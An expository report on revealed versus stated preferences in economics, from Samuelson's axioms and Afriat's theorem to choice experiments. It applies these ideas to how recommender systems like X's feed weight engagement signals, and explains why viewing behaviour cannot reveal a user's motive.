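# Revealed and Stated Preferences as Evidence for Recommendations, and Why Behaviour Does Not Show Motive

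## What revealed and stated preferences are

Revealed preference and stated preference are two kinds of evidence about what people want. A revealed preference is a ranking of options that an observer infers from what a person chose over the other available options. A stated preference is a ranking inferred from what the person says in a survey, rating or written request. Economists developed both ideas to study consumers. Recommender systems, the programs that pick videos, posts or products for each user, can learn from the same kinds of evidence, using clicks, viewing time and purchases, or ratings and answers to questions.

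Revealed and stated preferences can seem to contrast sharply. Suppose a person almost always finishes videos about celebrity feuds but, when the app asks, says they would like to see fewer of them. Finishing the videos is evidence that the person kept watching when they could have stopped. The answer is evidence that, when asked, they preferred a feed with fewer such videos to the one they had. These facts do not conflict, because the person was choosing between the rest of a video and whatever was one swipe away in the first case, and between two kinds of feed in the second. They conflict only if someone treats both as measurements of a single thing, "what the person wants", and then has to decide which measurement is wrong.

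This report distinguishes between behaviour, preference, motive and benefit. Behaviour is what the person did, which here was watching to the end. A preference is a ranking of two or more options. A motive is the reason that actually led the person to act, as distinct from other reasons that would fit the same act. Here it might be curiosity or boredom. Benefit is whatever good the watching did them. None of these follows from another without a further premise. For example, a dinner guest can prefer cake to fruit, take the cake out of politeness to the host, and feel worse afterwards. Some economists also speak of a normative or reflective preference, meaning what a person would choose on deliberation. The stated wish for fewer feud videos may be a reflective preference, but people also answer survey questions in a hurry.

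Economists have often treated these notions as the same for convenience. In *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, Rubinstein and Salant (2008) identify three assumptions in the standard approach: the chooser sees the same options as the observer, the choices are consistent with maximising some ranking, and that ranking is the one in the chooser's mind. They see no reason to assume the third in advance, and they note that economists who make claims about welfare mean the mental ranking.

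### Samuelson's attempt to do without utility

Economists of the late nineteenth century explained purchases by utility, which many of them understood as a quantity of satisfaction in the buyer's mind, but nobody could measure it. In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, the American economist Paul Samuelson (1970) recalled that the explanation had become circular. When critics asked what people maximised, defenders replied that people would not have acted as they did unless the act gave them the most satisfaction. Samuelson remarked that without utility, all that remains of this argument is that "people do what they do".

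By the 1930s the leading theorists had stopped treating utility as a quantity and kept only the consumer's ranking of baskets of goods. They drew this ranking as indifference curves, each of which joins all the baskets a consumer values equally. In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), Samuelson argued that this change did not go far enough. He held that introspection is no better a guide to the shape of indifference curves than to utility itself, so even the most modern analysis still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". He wanted to know what the theory implied about prices and quantities, which an observer can record, and therefore what records would refute it.

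The answer came from an argument in class, when Samuelson's teacher Gottfried Haberler objected to the shape Samuelson had given the indifference curves. Samuelson replied on impulse that if the curves had the opposite shape, the price indices in Haberler's own doctoral thesis were no good. On reflection, he saw that an observer who knows the prices and purchases on just two occasions can sometimes show that no ranking could explain the purchases.

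That test became the weak axiom of revealed preference. As Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock define it in *Transitivity of preferences*, a shopper who buys basket x when a different basket y costs no more reveals a preference for x over y, and the axiom forbids the same shopper from revealing a preference for y over x. The cost of basket x at prices p, written p·x, is the price of each good times its quantity, added up. If the shopper buys x at prices p, with p·x ≥ p·y, and on another occasion buys y at prices q, the axiom requires that q·x > q·y, meaning that x cost more than y when the shopper bought y.

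Suppose a shopper buys only bread and cheese. Let (8,2) stand for eight loaves of bread and two cheeses, and (2,8) for two loaves and eight cheeses. In the first week both goods cost 1 and the shopper buys (8,2). In the second week the shopper buys (2,8). Whether the second choice is consistent with the first depends on the second week's prices.

| Occasion | Prices of bread and cheese | Cost of (8,2) | Cost of (2,8) | Purchase |
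|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | (1,1) | 8×1 + 2×1 = 10 | 2×1 + 8×1 = 10 | (8,2) |
| Second week, case A | (1,2) | 8×1 + 2×2 = 12 | 2×1 + 8×2 = 18 | (2,8) |
| Second week, case B | (2,1) | 8×2 + 2×1 = 18 | 2×2 + 8×1 = 12 | (2,8) |

In the first week the shopper could have had (2,8) for the same 10 and took (8,2), which reveals a preference for (8,2). In case A the shopper then spends 18 on (2,8) while (8,2) is on sale for 12. That reveals the reverse preference and violates the axiom. In case B the shopper again buys (2,8), but spends only 12, and (8,2) would have cost 18. The old basket was unaffordable, so the second purchase is no evidence against the first ranking. The shopper does the same thing in both cases, and only the menu, the set of options open to them, differs. (The method counts the amount the shopper spends as the budget, and ignores whatever stayed in the wallet.)

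The axiom also yields forecasts. Suppose the price of bread doubles from its first-week level, the other price stays the same, and the shopper has 18 to spend, just enough to buy (8,2) again. The axiom implies that they will buy no more than eight loaves. Any basket that now costs 18 and contains more than eight loaves would have cost less than 10 in the first week, when the shopper chose (8,2) instead. Because (8,2) is still affordable, buying such a basket now would break the axiom. Cherchye and colleagues credit Samuelson with the general result that demand satisfies the weak axiom only if a price rise compensated in this way does not raise demand for the good.

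Suppose the shopper spends the 18 on (5,8). They have revealed a preference for this basket over the old one, and an economist would ordinarily say that the change in prices and income has left them better off. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, Samuelson wanted a way to tell from choices whether a price change had improved a consumer's position when he wrote in 1938. But "better off" here means higher in the shopper's own ranking. To conclude that the shopper benefits, we must also assume that people rank baskets by how much good the contents will do them.

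### From consistent choices to a utility function

Comparing purchases two at a time can miss an inconsistency. Suppose a shopper has 2 euros a day and buys one piece of fruit each day. On Monday an apple costs 2 euros, a pear 1 and a plum 3, and the shopper buys the apple. On Tuesday the apple costs 3, the pear 2 and the plum 1, and they buy the pear. On Wednesday the apple costs 1, the pear 3 and the plum 2, and they buy the plum. These choices reveal a preference for apple over pear, pear over plum, and plum over apple, which no ranking can satisfy. Yet no pair of days breaks the weak axiom. On Tuesday, for instance, the shopper could not afford the apple, so buying the pear does not conflict with Monday's choice.

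Samuelson conjectured that ruling out such circles, however long, would make consistent choice equivalent to maximising a ranking, but he could not prove it and left the conjecture out of the published paper. The required condition, the strong axiom of revealed preference, forbids any chain of revealed preferences that leads back to its starting point through different baskets. Hendrik Houthakker proved in 1950 that a consumer's demand satisfies this axiom exactly when the consumer behaves as if maximising a utility function. By this stage, "utility" had come to mean a number that represents how an option ranks for a person, with higher numbers for higher-ranked options. The number need not measure a feeling. With only two goods, as in the bread and cheese example, the weak axiom already implies the strong one.

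Houthakker's theorem concerns a complete demand function, which gives the purchase at every combination of prices and income. Real records are finite, and Sydney Afriat dealt with those in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, a 1964 discussion paper published in 1967. Afriat's theorem is that some continuous, increasing utility function fits a finite record if and only if the record satisfies the generalised axiom. This axiom is slightly looser than the strong axiom. It allows ties between baskets but forbids a circle in which at least one rejected basket was strictly cheaper than the one bought. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) give a modern statement and proof in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*.

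The proof also supplies a recipe. Number the purchases, and for each purchase t, of basket x_t at prices p_t, look for a utility level u_t and a positive weight λ_t (roughly, the value of one more euro at that point) such that for every pair of purchases s and t

u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t p_t·(x_s − x_t).

If such numbers exist, the function U(x) = min_t [u_t + λ_t p_t·(x − x_t)] fits every purchase in the record. Finding the numbers is a routine linear programming problem.

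Case B is small enough to do by hand. At first-week prices the two baskets cost the same, so the inequality requires u₂ ≤ u₁. At second-week prices (8,2) costs 6 more than (2,8), so u₁ ≤ u₂ + 6λ₂. The values u₁ = 1, u₂ = 0 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 satisfy both. For a basket of a loaves and b cheeses the recipe then gives

U(a,b) = the smaller of a + b − 9 and 2a + b − 12.

This function assigns 1 to (8,2) and 0 to (2,8). No basket affordable in the first week scores above 1, and none affordable in the second scores above 0, so each purchase was as good as any basket affordable that week. For case A, the inequalities become u₂ ≤ u₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 6λ₂. No numbers satisfy both, because λ₂ is positive.

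The function is not unique. Setting u₁ = u₂ = 0 in case B also satisfies the inequalities, and the resulting function ranks the two baskets as equals, so we cannot tell from the two purchases whether the shopper prefers (8,2) or is indifferent. Crawford and De Rock (2013) note in *Empirical Revealed Preference* that many different preferences usually fit the same purchases, so an analyst can recover only a set of candidate rankings, with bounds that tend to tighten as observations accumulate. The exercise has content only if the candidates are restricted in some way. As Dziewulski and colleagues observe, a person who is indifferent between all baskets might buy anything, so total indifference fits every possible record, including case A. Afriat's theorem excludes total indifference by assuming that close to any basket there is another that the person ranks higher. This assumption is plausible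 for someone buying groceries, but less obviously so for a viewer at the end of a long evening.

The recipe takes prices and quantities and produces a function that reproduces the shopper's purchases and helps to predict others. It uses no information about why the shopper bought bread. One shopper may buy eight loaves because she loves bread and another to feed the ducks, but if their purchases match, the same functions fit both. Samuelson compared this with physics. Physicists find it useful to describe a falling apple as following the path that minimises a certain integral, but nobody concludes that the apple deliberates. Rubinstein and Salant give the extreme example of a person whose choices, through some fault or a bad rule of thumb, consistently minimise their own happiness. Those choices pass every test of consistency, so an analyst could construct a utility function from them, but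 it would rank the options in exactly the wrong order for the person's well-being.

Beck (2024) notes in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that the revealed preference programme was intended to remove utility from economics but ended up developing tools for deriving utility functions from choices. Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, treats revealed preference as a family of theories that differ sharply. Philosophers still dispute whether a preference is a mental state or only a pattern in choices, but the theorems above hold on either view.

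### Asking people instead

No shop sells a cleaner river or a quieter street, so economists cannot infer from purchases how much people value them. The same problem arises with products that do not exist yet, and with existing products whose features always occur together. If every fast car at a dealership is also German and expensive, the sales records cannot show whether buyers cared about the speed or the brand. In these cases economists use stated preferences, which they collect in three main ways.

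Ratings are the simplest way to state a preference. The person scores an option on a scale, such as one to five stars or "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A rating is quick to give and gives some idea of how strong the preference is, but it doesn't force a trade-off, because someone can give everything five stars.

A willingness-to-pay question asks people to weigh a change against money. A survey might describe a plan to restore a stretch of river and ask for the most the household would pay each year towards it, or name an amount and ask whether it would pay that much. Economists call this contingent valuation because the value is contingent on the scenario in the question.

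In a choice experiment, people choose between described options, each of which is a bundle of attributes. A phone might vary in brand (two options), shape (three), size (three) and memory (four), which makes 2×3×3×4 = 72 possible phones. That is too many to show anyone, so the researcher selects a subset in which the attributes vary independently, so that the effect of each can be estimated separately. A statistical model then estimates how much weight each attribute carries. Suppose one train takes 40 minutes and costs 5 euros, and another takes 55 minutes and costs 3. If the estimated weights are −0.04 per minute and −0.2 per euro, their ratio puts the value of a minute at 20 cents. The 15 minutes saved are worth 3 euros and cost 2, so the faster train scores 0.2 higher on the model's scale. In the usual model, the logit, a difference of 0.2 means that people choose the faster train about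 55 per cent of the time.

The same model works on records of real journeys. Daniel McFadden used travellers' existing choices to forecast demand for the Bay Area Rapid Transit system around San Francisco before it was built, so studying a new option does not always require a survey. He could do this because the new trains could be described by attributes, such as time and cost, that travellers were already trading off. A choice experiment differs from revealed preference because respondents' answers have no consequences for them, so they can tick the faster train and still go home by the usual one. The researcher has full control over the options but loses the assurance that comes from people living with what they choose, and survey answers have biases of their own.

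### What the revealed-preference method assumes

Inferring a ranking from a purchase requires assumptions that the bread and cheese example satisfied by construction. The first is that the observer knows which bundles the buyer could have chosen. In the example, the prices and the sum spent determined these. But if the shop had only two cheeses left in the first week, (2,8) was not available, so the purchase of (8,2) does not show that the buyer preferred it to (2,8), and case A is no longer a violation.

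The chooser must also see the menu as the observer does. Rubinstein and Salant describe someone who receives the files of two candidates, A and B, in an alphabetical pile and takes the top file, A, without considering what either contains. An observer might still infer a preference for candidate A. Order matters in many ordinary settings, such as online shops, where a buyer who takes the first acceptable product can choose differently when the same products are listed in a different order. Rubinstein and Salant argue that a theory of choice should use the order when it is recorded.

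Choices also depend on beliefs. Beck points out that standard consumer theory usually leaves beliefs out, because it assumes that buyers know everything relevant about what they are buying. One of Beck's examples, from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, is Sam, who eats a whole spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado. An observer who infers that Sam likes wasabi will make bad predictions about what Sam eats next. Similarly, a viewer who opens a video because of a misleading title is acting on a false belief about it, and may not find out for at least the first few seconds.

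A choice reveals a preference only between alternatives the person could have brought about. Eating at a canteen that serves one dish doesn't show which dishes someone prefers. Some preferences never show up in anyone's choices because no single person controls the outcome. Rubinstein and Salant prove this with a small game, which can be pictured as two friends choosing between two messaging apps. Both would most like to be together on the first app, then together on the second, and least of all on different apps. If both are on the second, neither gains by leaving alone, so their behaviour shows only that each prefers being together there to being apart. No choice open to either of them reveals that both would rather be together on the first.

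Finally, tastes must stay the same while the observer collects the data. The shopper in case A may have stopped liking bread between the two weeks. Each purchase would then fit a different ranking, and the violation would reflect a change over time. An analyst can usually repair this kind of failure by describing the options more finely. In another of Thoma's examples, which Beck discusses, a person drinks coffee one day for the taste and tea the next to stay calm before an important meeting. The choices look inconsistent unless the analyst treats "tea before a meeting" as a different option from "tea". But if every occasion gets its own option, no two choices can contradict each other, and none of them helps to predict the next. The same problem arises in deciding whether watching on a lunch break and watching in the small hours are different options. An analyst who has only the titles and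 viewing times of finished feud videos cannot tell whether tiredness belongs in the description of the option.

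## How recommenders turn clicks, watch time and purchases into rankings

A recommender system has a large number of records of what people clicked, watched and bought, and it has to turn them into a ranking. Most major platforms use engagement-based ranking, which orders items by how likely the user is to interact with them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) describes this as ranking by revealed preference, because the platform treats engagement with a post as a sign that the person wants to see it. One of the most detailed public examples is the "For You" feed on X, formerly Twitter, which published the feed's working code and settings in August 2026.

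### From a request to a score

When someone opens the feed on X, the system fetches their recent activity and the list of accounts they follow. It then gathers recent posts by those accounts and searches everyone else's posts with a retrieval model, which turns the user and each post into a list of numbers and picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. According to the notes that accompany the code (X, 2026), filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the person has already seen, and posts from accounts the person has blocked or muted. A second model scores the remaining posts, and the system sorts them by score. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post about the August code, reports that the system starts with a few thousand candidates, keeps 50 after ranking, and sends the person 35. It keeps the extra 15 because safety checks after the ranking may remove some posts.

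The app then logs what the person does. A row in the log might hold the user, the post, its place in the feed, and that the user stopped for eleven seconds and tapped "like". To train a model, engineers turn each row into labels. The label for each kind of action is 1 if the person did it and 0 if not, and the label for viewing time is a number of seconds. This requires rules, such as whether a like still counts if the person takes it back a second later. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian news report on the August release, describes one such rule at X. A block or a report affects the ranking only if the post reached the person through the home feed. If a group shares a link and everyone opens the post to report it, those reports should not have the same effect.

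Next, the model learns to predict the labels from the person's history and the post. For a yes-or-no action, the usual training method penalises a prediction p by −log p when the action happened and by −log(1 − p) when it did not. Suppose people liked the post in one in ten of the rows that the model cannot distinguish. The average penalty for those rows is lowest at p = 0.1, so the model learns to output the share of them in which the action happened. Its output forecasts behaviour under the conditions in which the app collected the log.

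X's model makes a separate forecast for each kind of action, and the system adds them up:

score = Σ wᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

Here P(actionᵢ) is the predicted probability that this viewer takes action i, and wᵢ is the weight the company gives that action. For example, a hypothetical platform might predict three actions, with a weight of 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and 5 for a stay of two minutes.

| Post | Like | Reply | Two-minute stay | Score |
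|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 | 0.01 × 10 = 0.10 | 0.10 × 5 = 0.50 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.03 × 1 = 0.03 | 0.06 × 10 = 0.60 | 0.12 × 5 = 0.60 | 1.23 |

Post B ranks first, although among 1,000 such viewers it would get about 30 likes and post A about 100. If all three weights were 1, the posts would tie at 0.21. If a like has a weight of 1, a reply a weight of r and a stay a weight of s, post A ranks first only when 5r + 2s is less than 7. Even if the model predicted all six probabilities exactly, whoever sets r and s would still decide which post ranks first.

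After computing the sum, X's system multiplies the score of an author's second post by 0.625 and that of the third by 0.4375, so that one prolific account does not fill the feed. It also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by 0.75. It then reorders the list so that similar posts are less likely to appear next to each other.

### Who sets the weights

Staff at the company set the weights. The model learns the probabilities from the log, but nothing in the log determines how many likes a reply is worth. Twitter published its weights in spring 2023. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan noted that no major platform had done so before, and that Twitter kept the weights in a separate file because staff changed them so often. PostEverywhere, a vendor of social media software, lists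 the ten actions that Twitter predicted in April 2023:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Reply that the post's author then engages with | 75 |
| Reply | 13.5 |
| Visit to the author's profile, with a like or reply there | 12 |
| Click into the conversation, with a like or reply there | 11 |
| Click into the conversation and a stay of at least two minutes | 10 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
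| Watching at least half of a video | 0.005 |
| Negative feedback, such as "not interested" | −74 |
| Report | −369 |

X has since replaced this formula. By May 2026 it was predicting fifteen actions with a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, adapted from the language model Grok-1. Engineers used to design many of the model's inputs by hand, but X says that it has removed all of these and that the model now works from the person's own history of likes, replies and shares. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty predictions in the August version. A like still had a weight of 0.5 and a repost 1, but a reply had dropped from 13.5 to 5, and copying a post's link had a weight of 20. In early December 2026, a user named Mick read the code and reported new weights in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, including 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested", which had been −43.2 in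 August.

Each weight multiplies the chance that this particular viewer will take the action, and the number of likes or reports a post has already received is not part of the sum. X added a note to the code to explain this after some people divided the 234 points for a report in the August release by the 0.5 for a like and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. According to Antipov, a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If a viewer has a 2 per cent chance of liking a post and a 0.002 per cent chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.01 to the score and the report takes off about 0.005. The large weight therefore partly makes up for the rarity of reports, and nobody can tell from it alone how bad X considers a report.

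If the aim is to show people what they want, the weights also reflect assumptions about what that is. In August, following a link out of X had a weight of 0.2, less than half that of a like, although the linked article may be the most useful thing the reader finds all day. A large weight on replies assumes that people want to see the kind of post they reply to. A study of 715 X users gives some reason to doubt this. *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes how researchers compared each user's answers to a questionnaire about values with the posts in that user's feeds. The For You feed was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with the user's values than posts that fitted them. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, the first author, Ziv Epstein, says the mismatch lies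 in replies, which made up only 6.8 per cent of interactions. The study does not prove that these users would rather not have seen the posts, since people may want to see a post that offends them, if only to answer it. But it suggests that a reply is poor evidence of approval.

X also gives some replies more weight than others. If the author and the viewer follow each other, a bonus raises the reply weight on the author's original posts from 5 to 20. Mick also reports that X now labels posts that fish for replies and, according to X's description of the label, does not count predicted replies when ranking them. Mick could not confirm that this rule is in effect.

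Companies can use experiments as well as judgement to set weights. Milli and colleagues note that platforms run A/B tests, which give different ranking algorithms to random groups of users, and look for the one that best keeps people coming back. These tests can show whether a weight of 5 or 13.5 is better for keeping users. But coming back is also a behaviour, and someone still has to decide whether it is a good measure of what users want.

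### A menu the system picked

The shopper with the bread and cheese chose from the options that prices and a budget allowed, while someone using a feed chooses from the options that the ranking system selects. If they watch the third video to the end, that is no evidence about the posts the system filtered out before the feed loaded, which are nearly all the posts there are.

A platform often knows which items it sent to a person but not which ones the person saw. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) examined six months of logs from a mobile news app, covering 1,583 user profiles and 17,512 clicks. The logs recorded which articles the app had put on each person's recommendation list for the day, but not whether an article ever appeared on the person's screen or whether the recommendation came before the click. People also reached articles through headlines, search and notifications.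 The day's list contained the article that the person clicked in 11.29 per cent of cases, against 9.13 per cent for a comparison list drawn from the same day's pool. The recommendations did somewhat better than chance, but most clicks went to articles that were not on the list, so an analyst who assumed that people were choosing from the list would have misread those clicks.

X's model also scores each candidate post against the viewer's history without access to the other candidates. X says this keeps a post's score the same whatever else is in the batch, so the system can store and reuse it. But people choose among the things in front of them, and a middling joke between two advertisements may get a click that it would lose beside a better joke. In Samuelson's method, every choice is evidence about one option compared with another. Converting the log into a table of single posts, each marked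 1 or 0, removes the information about what each post was compared with.

### Correcting for position

People see and click items near the top of a list more often than items lower down, partly because of their position rather than their content. Engineers can correct for some of this position bias. Suppose 100 people are shown a feed. All of them see the top post, and 10 click it. Only 40 scroll far enough to see a lower post, of whom 6 click it and 34 don't. The log records a 0 for all 94 people who didn't click the lower post, so a model trained on it counts the 60 who never saw the post as having rejected it.

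If a person must see a post before clicking it, then

P(click) = P(seen at that place) × P(click once seen).

Dividing each post's click rate by its chance of being seen gives 0.10 / 1 = 10 per cent for the top post and 0.06 / 0.40 = 15 per cent for the lower one. The lower post, which was behind in the raw log, is now ahead. Engineers can get the same effect in training by counting each click as one divided by the chance that the person saw the post. Each of the lower post's 6 clicks then counts as 2.5, which makes 15 per hundred. This method is called inverse propensity weighting, where "propensity" means the chance of being seen.

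The most reliable way to estimate the 40 per cent figure is an experiment in which the app randomly shuffles the top posts for a small share of users. If the same posts get 40 per cent as many clicks in the lower place as in the top one, the place must account for the difference. The app can instead use records of what appeared on the screen, but people who scroll a long way may click more readily on everything. In that case, 15 per cent is too high a forecast for the whole audience.

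The correction makes posts shown at different depths comparable, but it assumes that a post's place affects only whether people see it. That assumption fails if people click the first result because they trust the ranking. The correction also becomes erratic far down the list. At a place that 1 per cent of people reach, each click counts as 100, so one accidental click can make a post look popular. The correction cannot be applied to a post the system never showed, because the post has no clicks and its chance of being seen is zero. Even when the correction works, it gives only the rate at which people click on a post they have seen. The 15 per cent may have clicked out of interest, or because the headline misled them.

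### How one ranking shapes the next

Clicks on today's feed become training data for tomorrow's. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, describes a loop in which people's behaviour produces data, the algorithm learns from that data and shapes what people see, and what they see affects their behaviour. Small differences can grow as the loop repeats.

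Suppose two posts are equally appealing, and 10 per cent of the people who see either one click it. The system first shows each post to 100 people, and by chance the first gets 12 clicks and the second 8. It therefore ranks the first post at the top and puts the second lower, where only 40 per cent of users see it. Among the next 1,000 users, the first post gets 100 more clicks on average and the second 40. With those clicks added, the log has 112 clicks from 1,100 users for the first post and 48 from 1,100 for the second, or about 10 per cent against 4. A chance difference in the trial now looks like solid evidence that people prefer the first post by more than two to one. Correcting for position removes most of the gap, because only about 500 people saw the second post, and 48 clicks from 500 people is close to 10 per cent. But if the system had dropped the second post after the trial,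 there would be no later clicks to correct.

The MusicLab experiment, which Lerman describes, found the same pattern with real listeners. Participants rated songs by unknown artists, and the site ranked the songs by how often earlier participants had downloaded them. A few songs came to dominate, and a song's popularity varied widely between identical copies of the set-up. The songs' quality, which the researchers measured separately in a control condition, poorly predicted which ones succeeded. MusicLab used only a chart, without personal recommendations, so the loop doesn't depend on a sophisticated model.

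Platforms can weaken the loop by showing some posts that the ranking would have left out. The August version of X's system could move one post up to about fifteenth or sixteenth place in a feed if the post had fewer than 1,000 views and its author had fewer than 1,000 followers. By December, according to Mick, authors with up to 50,000 followers qualified. This produces data on posts that would otherwise have none, though many people never scroll that far.

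Two further effects are harder to counter. Authors learn which kinds of posts get a high weight in the ranking and write more of them. Users' tastes may shift as well. The revealed-preference method needs stable tastes, but the recommender's earlier guesses may be changing them. A person who watches many feud videos this year may have liked them all along, or may have picked up the habit from a feed that kept offering them.

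### What each signal records and misses

A click records that someone opened an item. In the news app that Park studied, clicks did not show how long people stayed, how much they read or whether they finished. The absence of a click is ambiguous too. A commuter who learns all they need from the headline "Train strike called off" scrolls on, leaving the same record as if the article had bored them.

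Watch time distinguishes people who leave a video at once from people who stay. Milli and colleagues cite a December 2021 report that TikTok predicted how long each user would watch a video, along with the chances of a like or a comment. Watch time can be measured in seconds or as a share of the video's length, and the two measures can produce different rankings. Someone who watches all of a 15-second clip and one minute of a ten-minute lecture has spent four times as long on the lecture but seen only a tenth of it, so the lecture ranks higher by seconds and the clip ranks higher by share. Neither measure detects when a viewer has left the room with the video still playing.

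Time spent is also the signal that people control least deliberately. In an article for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan welcomed the fact that Twitter's 2023 formula apparently did not predict whether a user would pause on a post while scrolling. The two-minute stay in that formula counted only after a click into the conversation. He argued that rewarding pauses while scrolling amplifies trashy content that people can't help staring at. X's August 2026 weights do include viewing time, at 0.004 per predicted second. If the prediction enters the sum in plain seconds, 15 seconds of expected viewing add 0.06 to a post's score, slightly more than a 10 per cent chance of a like adds.

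Purchases come closest to the choices Samuelson had in mind, because the buyer gives up money that could have gone on something else, and few people make a large purchase by accident. But a purchase record does not show who the item was for or whether the buyer will want another. Someone who has just bought a washing machine has shown a strong preference for having one, and is therefore unlikely to want another soon. A model with enough sales records can learn that the same customer buys coffee every month and a washing machine once in ten years. Sales records are less help when a man buys a picture book about diggers for his nephew. Unless he ticks the box for gift wrapping, his record is the same as that of a father who reads to his child about diggers every night, so the shop will probably recommend similar books to both.

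## Why a record of behaviour cannot show the motive behind it

A sales record leaves out the buyer's reasons, and those reasons can lapse while the record stays in the system. Trattner (2026), in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*, describes someone whose friend is having tests for a serious illness. For two weeks this person reads everything about the illness, watches explainer videos and opens headlines that promise new treatments. The results are reassuring, and the person moves on. The feed may keep showing posts about the illness, because for two weeks the person behaved like someone who wanted to know about it.

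A system that predicted more clicks on medical posts would have been right throughout those two weeks. It would have been wrong once the results arrived, because the clicks came from worry about a friend, which the log did not record.

### Four explanations of one finished video

Trattner points out that people may finish a video because they enjoy it, because it frightens them or because they are checking whether it is true, and that we cannot reliably tell these reasons apart from watch time alone. The video may also have played with nobody watching, in which case there was no motive. Suppose the video is about a new treatment for the friend's illness, and the log shows only that it played to the end. We would expect different behaviour under each explanation if the circumstances then changed.

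| Why the video played to the end | The friend gets good news | A doctor's verdict on the treatment appears at the start | The app pauses halfway and waits for a tap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | Keeps watching medical videos | Watches anyway | Taps and finishes |
| Fear | Soon loses interest | Leaves early if the verdict is comforting | Taps and finishes |
| Checking whether it is true | Has less reason to check | Reads the verdict and leaves | Taps if still unsure |
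| Left running | No change | No change | The video stays paused |

These are plausible guesses, and one viewer can have several motives at once. But any two rows differ in at least one column, so someone who could change the circumstances might be able to tell the explanations apart. The log covers only one set of circumstances, in which all four explanations lead to the same entry. Philosophers call it underdetermination when the same evidence fits several incompatible explanations.

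Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes the point exact. For fear and enjoyment it gives

P(fear | finished) / P(enjoyment | finished) = [P(fear) / P(enjoyment)] × [P(finished | fear) / P(finished | enjoyment)]

The left side is the odds of fear against enjoyment, given that the person finished the video. The first fraction on the right is the odds we started with, and the second is the probability that a frightened viewer finishes divided by the probability that a viewer who enjoys the video does. Suppose we start with odds of 1 to 3, and nine in ten viewers finish such a video whichever motive they have. The second fraction is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, so the odds are still 1 to 3. Each further finished video multiplies them by 1 again, however many the person watches. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an online post, makes the same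 point about theories in general. If two theories make identical predictions, no data will change their relative probability, even if one was less likely from the start. The post adds that this relative probability is irrelevant for prediction, since both theories predict the same things. It does matter for making recommendations that serve the viewer, because a frightened person may want fewer such videos and an enthusiast may want more.

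The log is evidence of motive if viewers with one motive are more likely to finish a video than viewers with another. Suppose nine in ten viewers who enjoy a video finish it, but only six in ten frightened viewers do. Each finished video then multiplies the odds of enjoyment against fear by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. Ten finished videos multiply them by about 58, provided the motive stays the same and each video counts as separate evidence. But the log can't supply these two rates, because it records how many people finished without sorting them by motive. To estimate the rates, somebody must first find viewers whose motives they know in some other way.

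### What the person believed

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 2000 that economists should abandon revealed preference, because choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory* (Berneman, 2016) illustrates the argument with an investor who buys one stock rather than another. To explain the purchase, we need to know that she wants larger returns and that she expects this stock to deliver them. If she had expected the other stock to return more, the same wish would have led her to buy that one. At its extreme, the argument implies that any set of choices is consistent with any set of preferences, given the right beliefs.

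Hausman grants that an observer who knows someone's beliefs can easily infer their preferences from their choices. Berneman thinks this concedes too much. Suppose an investor wants larger returns and believes that a soybean fund will do better than a mutual fund of equal risk, but buys the mutual fund by mistake or on a last-minute emotional impulse. An observer who knows her belief and sees her purchase would wrongly conclude that she prefers lower returns. If we insist instead that the purchase shows what she really believed, then nobody could know her beliefs until she had chosen, and those beliefs could not help anyone interpret the choice.

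Berneman also quotes the philosopher Donald Davidson, who observed that a person can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. Davidson's example is Oedipus, who killed his father without knowing the man was his father. Any reasons he had for killing his father were therefore not the reasons he acted on. Similarly, a viewer may love medical documentaries but finish one only because they fell asleep during it. Even a complete list of someone's tastes and beliefs would not show which of them led to a particular act.

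Mistaken beliefs also change what a choice is evidence of. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, Köszegi and Rabin (2008) imagine offering someone a bet on the next flip of a fair coin. A correct bet on heads gives her a 55 per cent chance of winning a dollar, and a correct bet on tails gives her a 45 per cent chance. Heads is therefore the better bet, with an overall chance of 27.5 per cent against 22.5. Suppose she has just seen six heads in a row and bets on tails. If all she wants is the dollar, she must think tails is more than 55 per cent likely, because 0.45p exceeds 0.55(1 − p) only when p, the probability she assigns to tails, is above 0.55. This is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is "due" after a run of heads.

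Suppose that after six heads the same person arranges to get blueberries if tails comes up and huckleberries if heads does, rather than the other way round. Because she believes tails is now more likely, her choice shows that she prefers blueberries. The same choice would show a preference for huckleberries in someone who believed that runs of heads tend to continue. If someone knew that the coin was fair, the choice would reveal nothing about which fruit they preferred, because either arrangement gives an even chance of each.

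Köszegi and Rabin also consider whether she bets on tails simply because she enjoys betting on a change. They call such tastes "wacky" and prefer the gambler's fallacy as an explanation, since it accounts for both the bets and the fruit. They think that economists can work out beliefs and preferences together if they assume that how much a person values a dollar does not depend on how the coin lands. That assumption is hard to doubt for coins. A click on the headline "Doctors stunned by new cure" is harder to interpret, because a hopeful reader and a sceptic who collects bad headlines may both open it.

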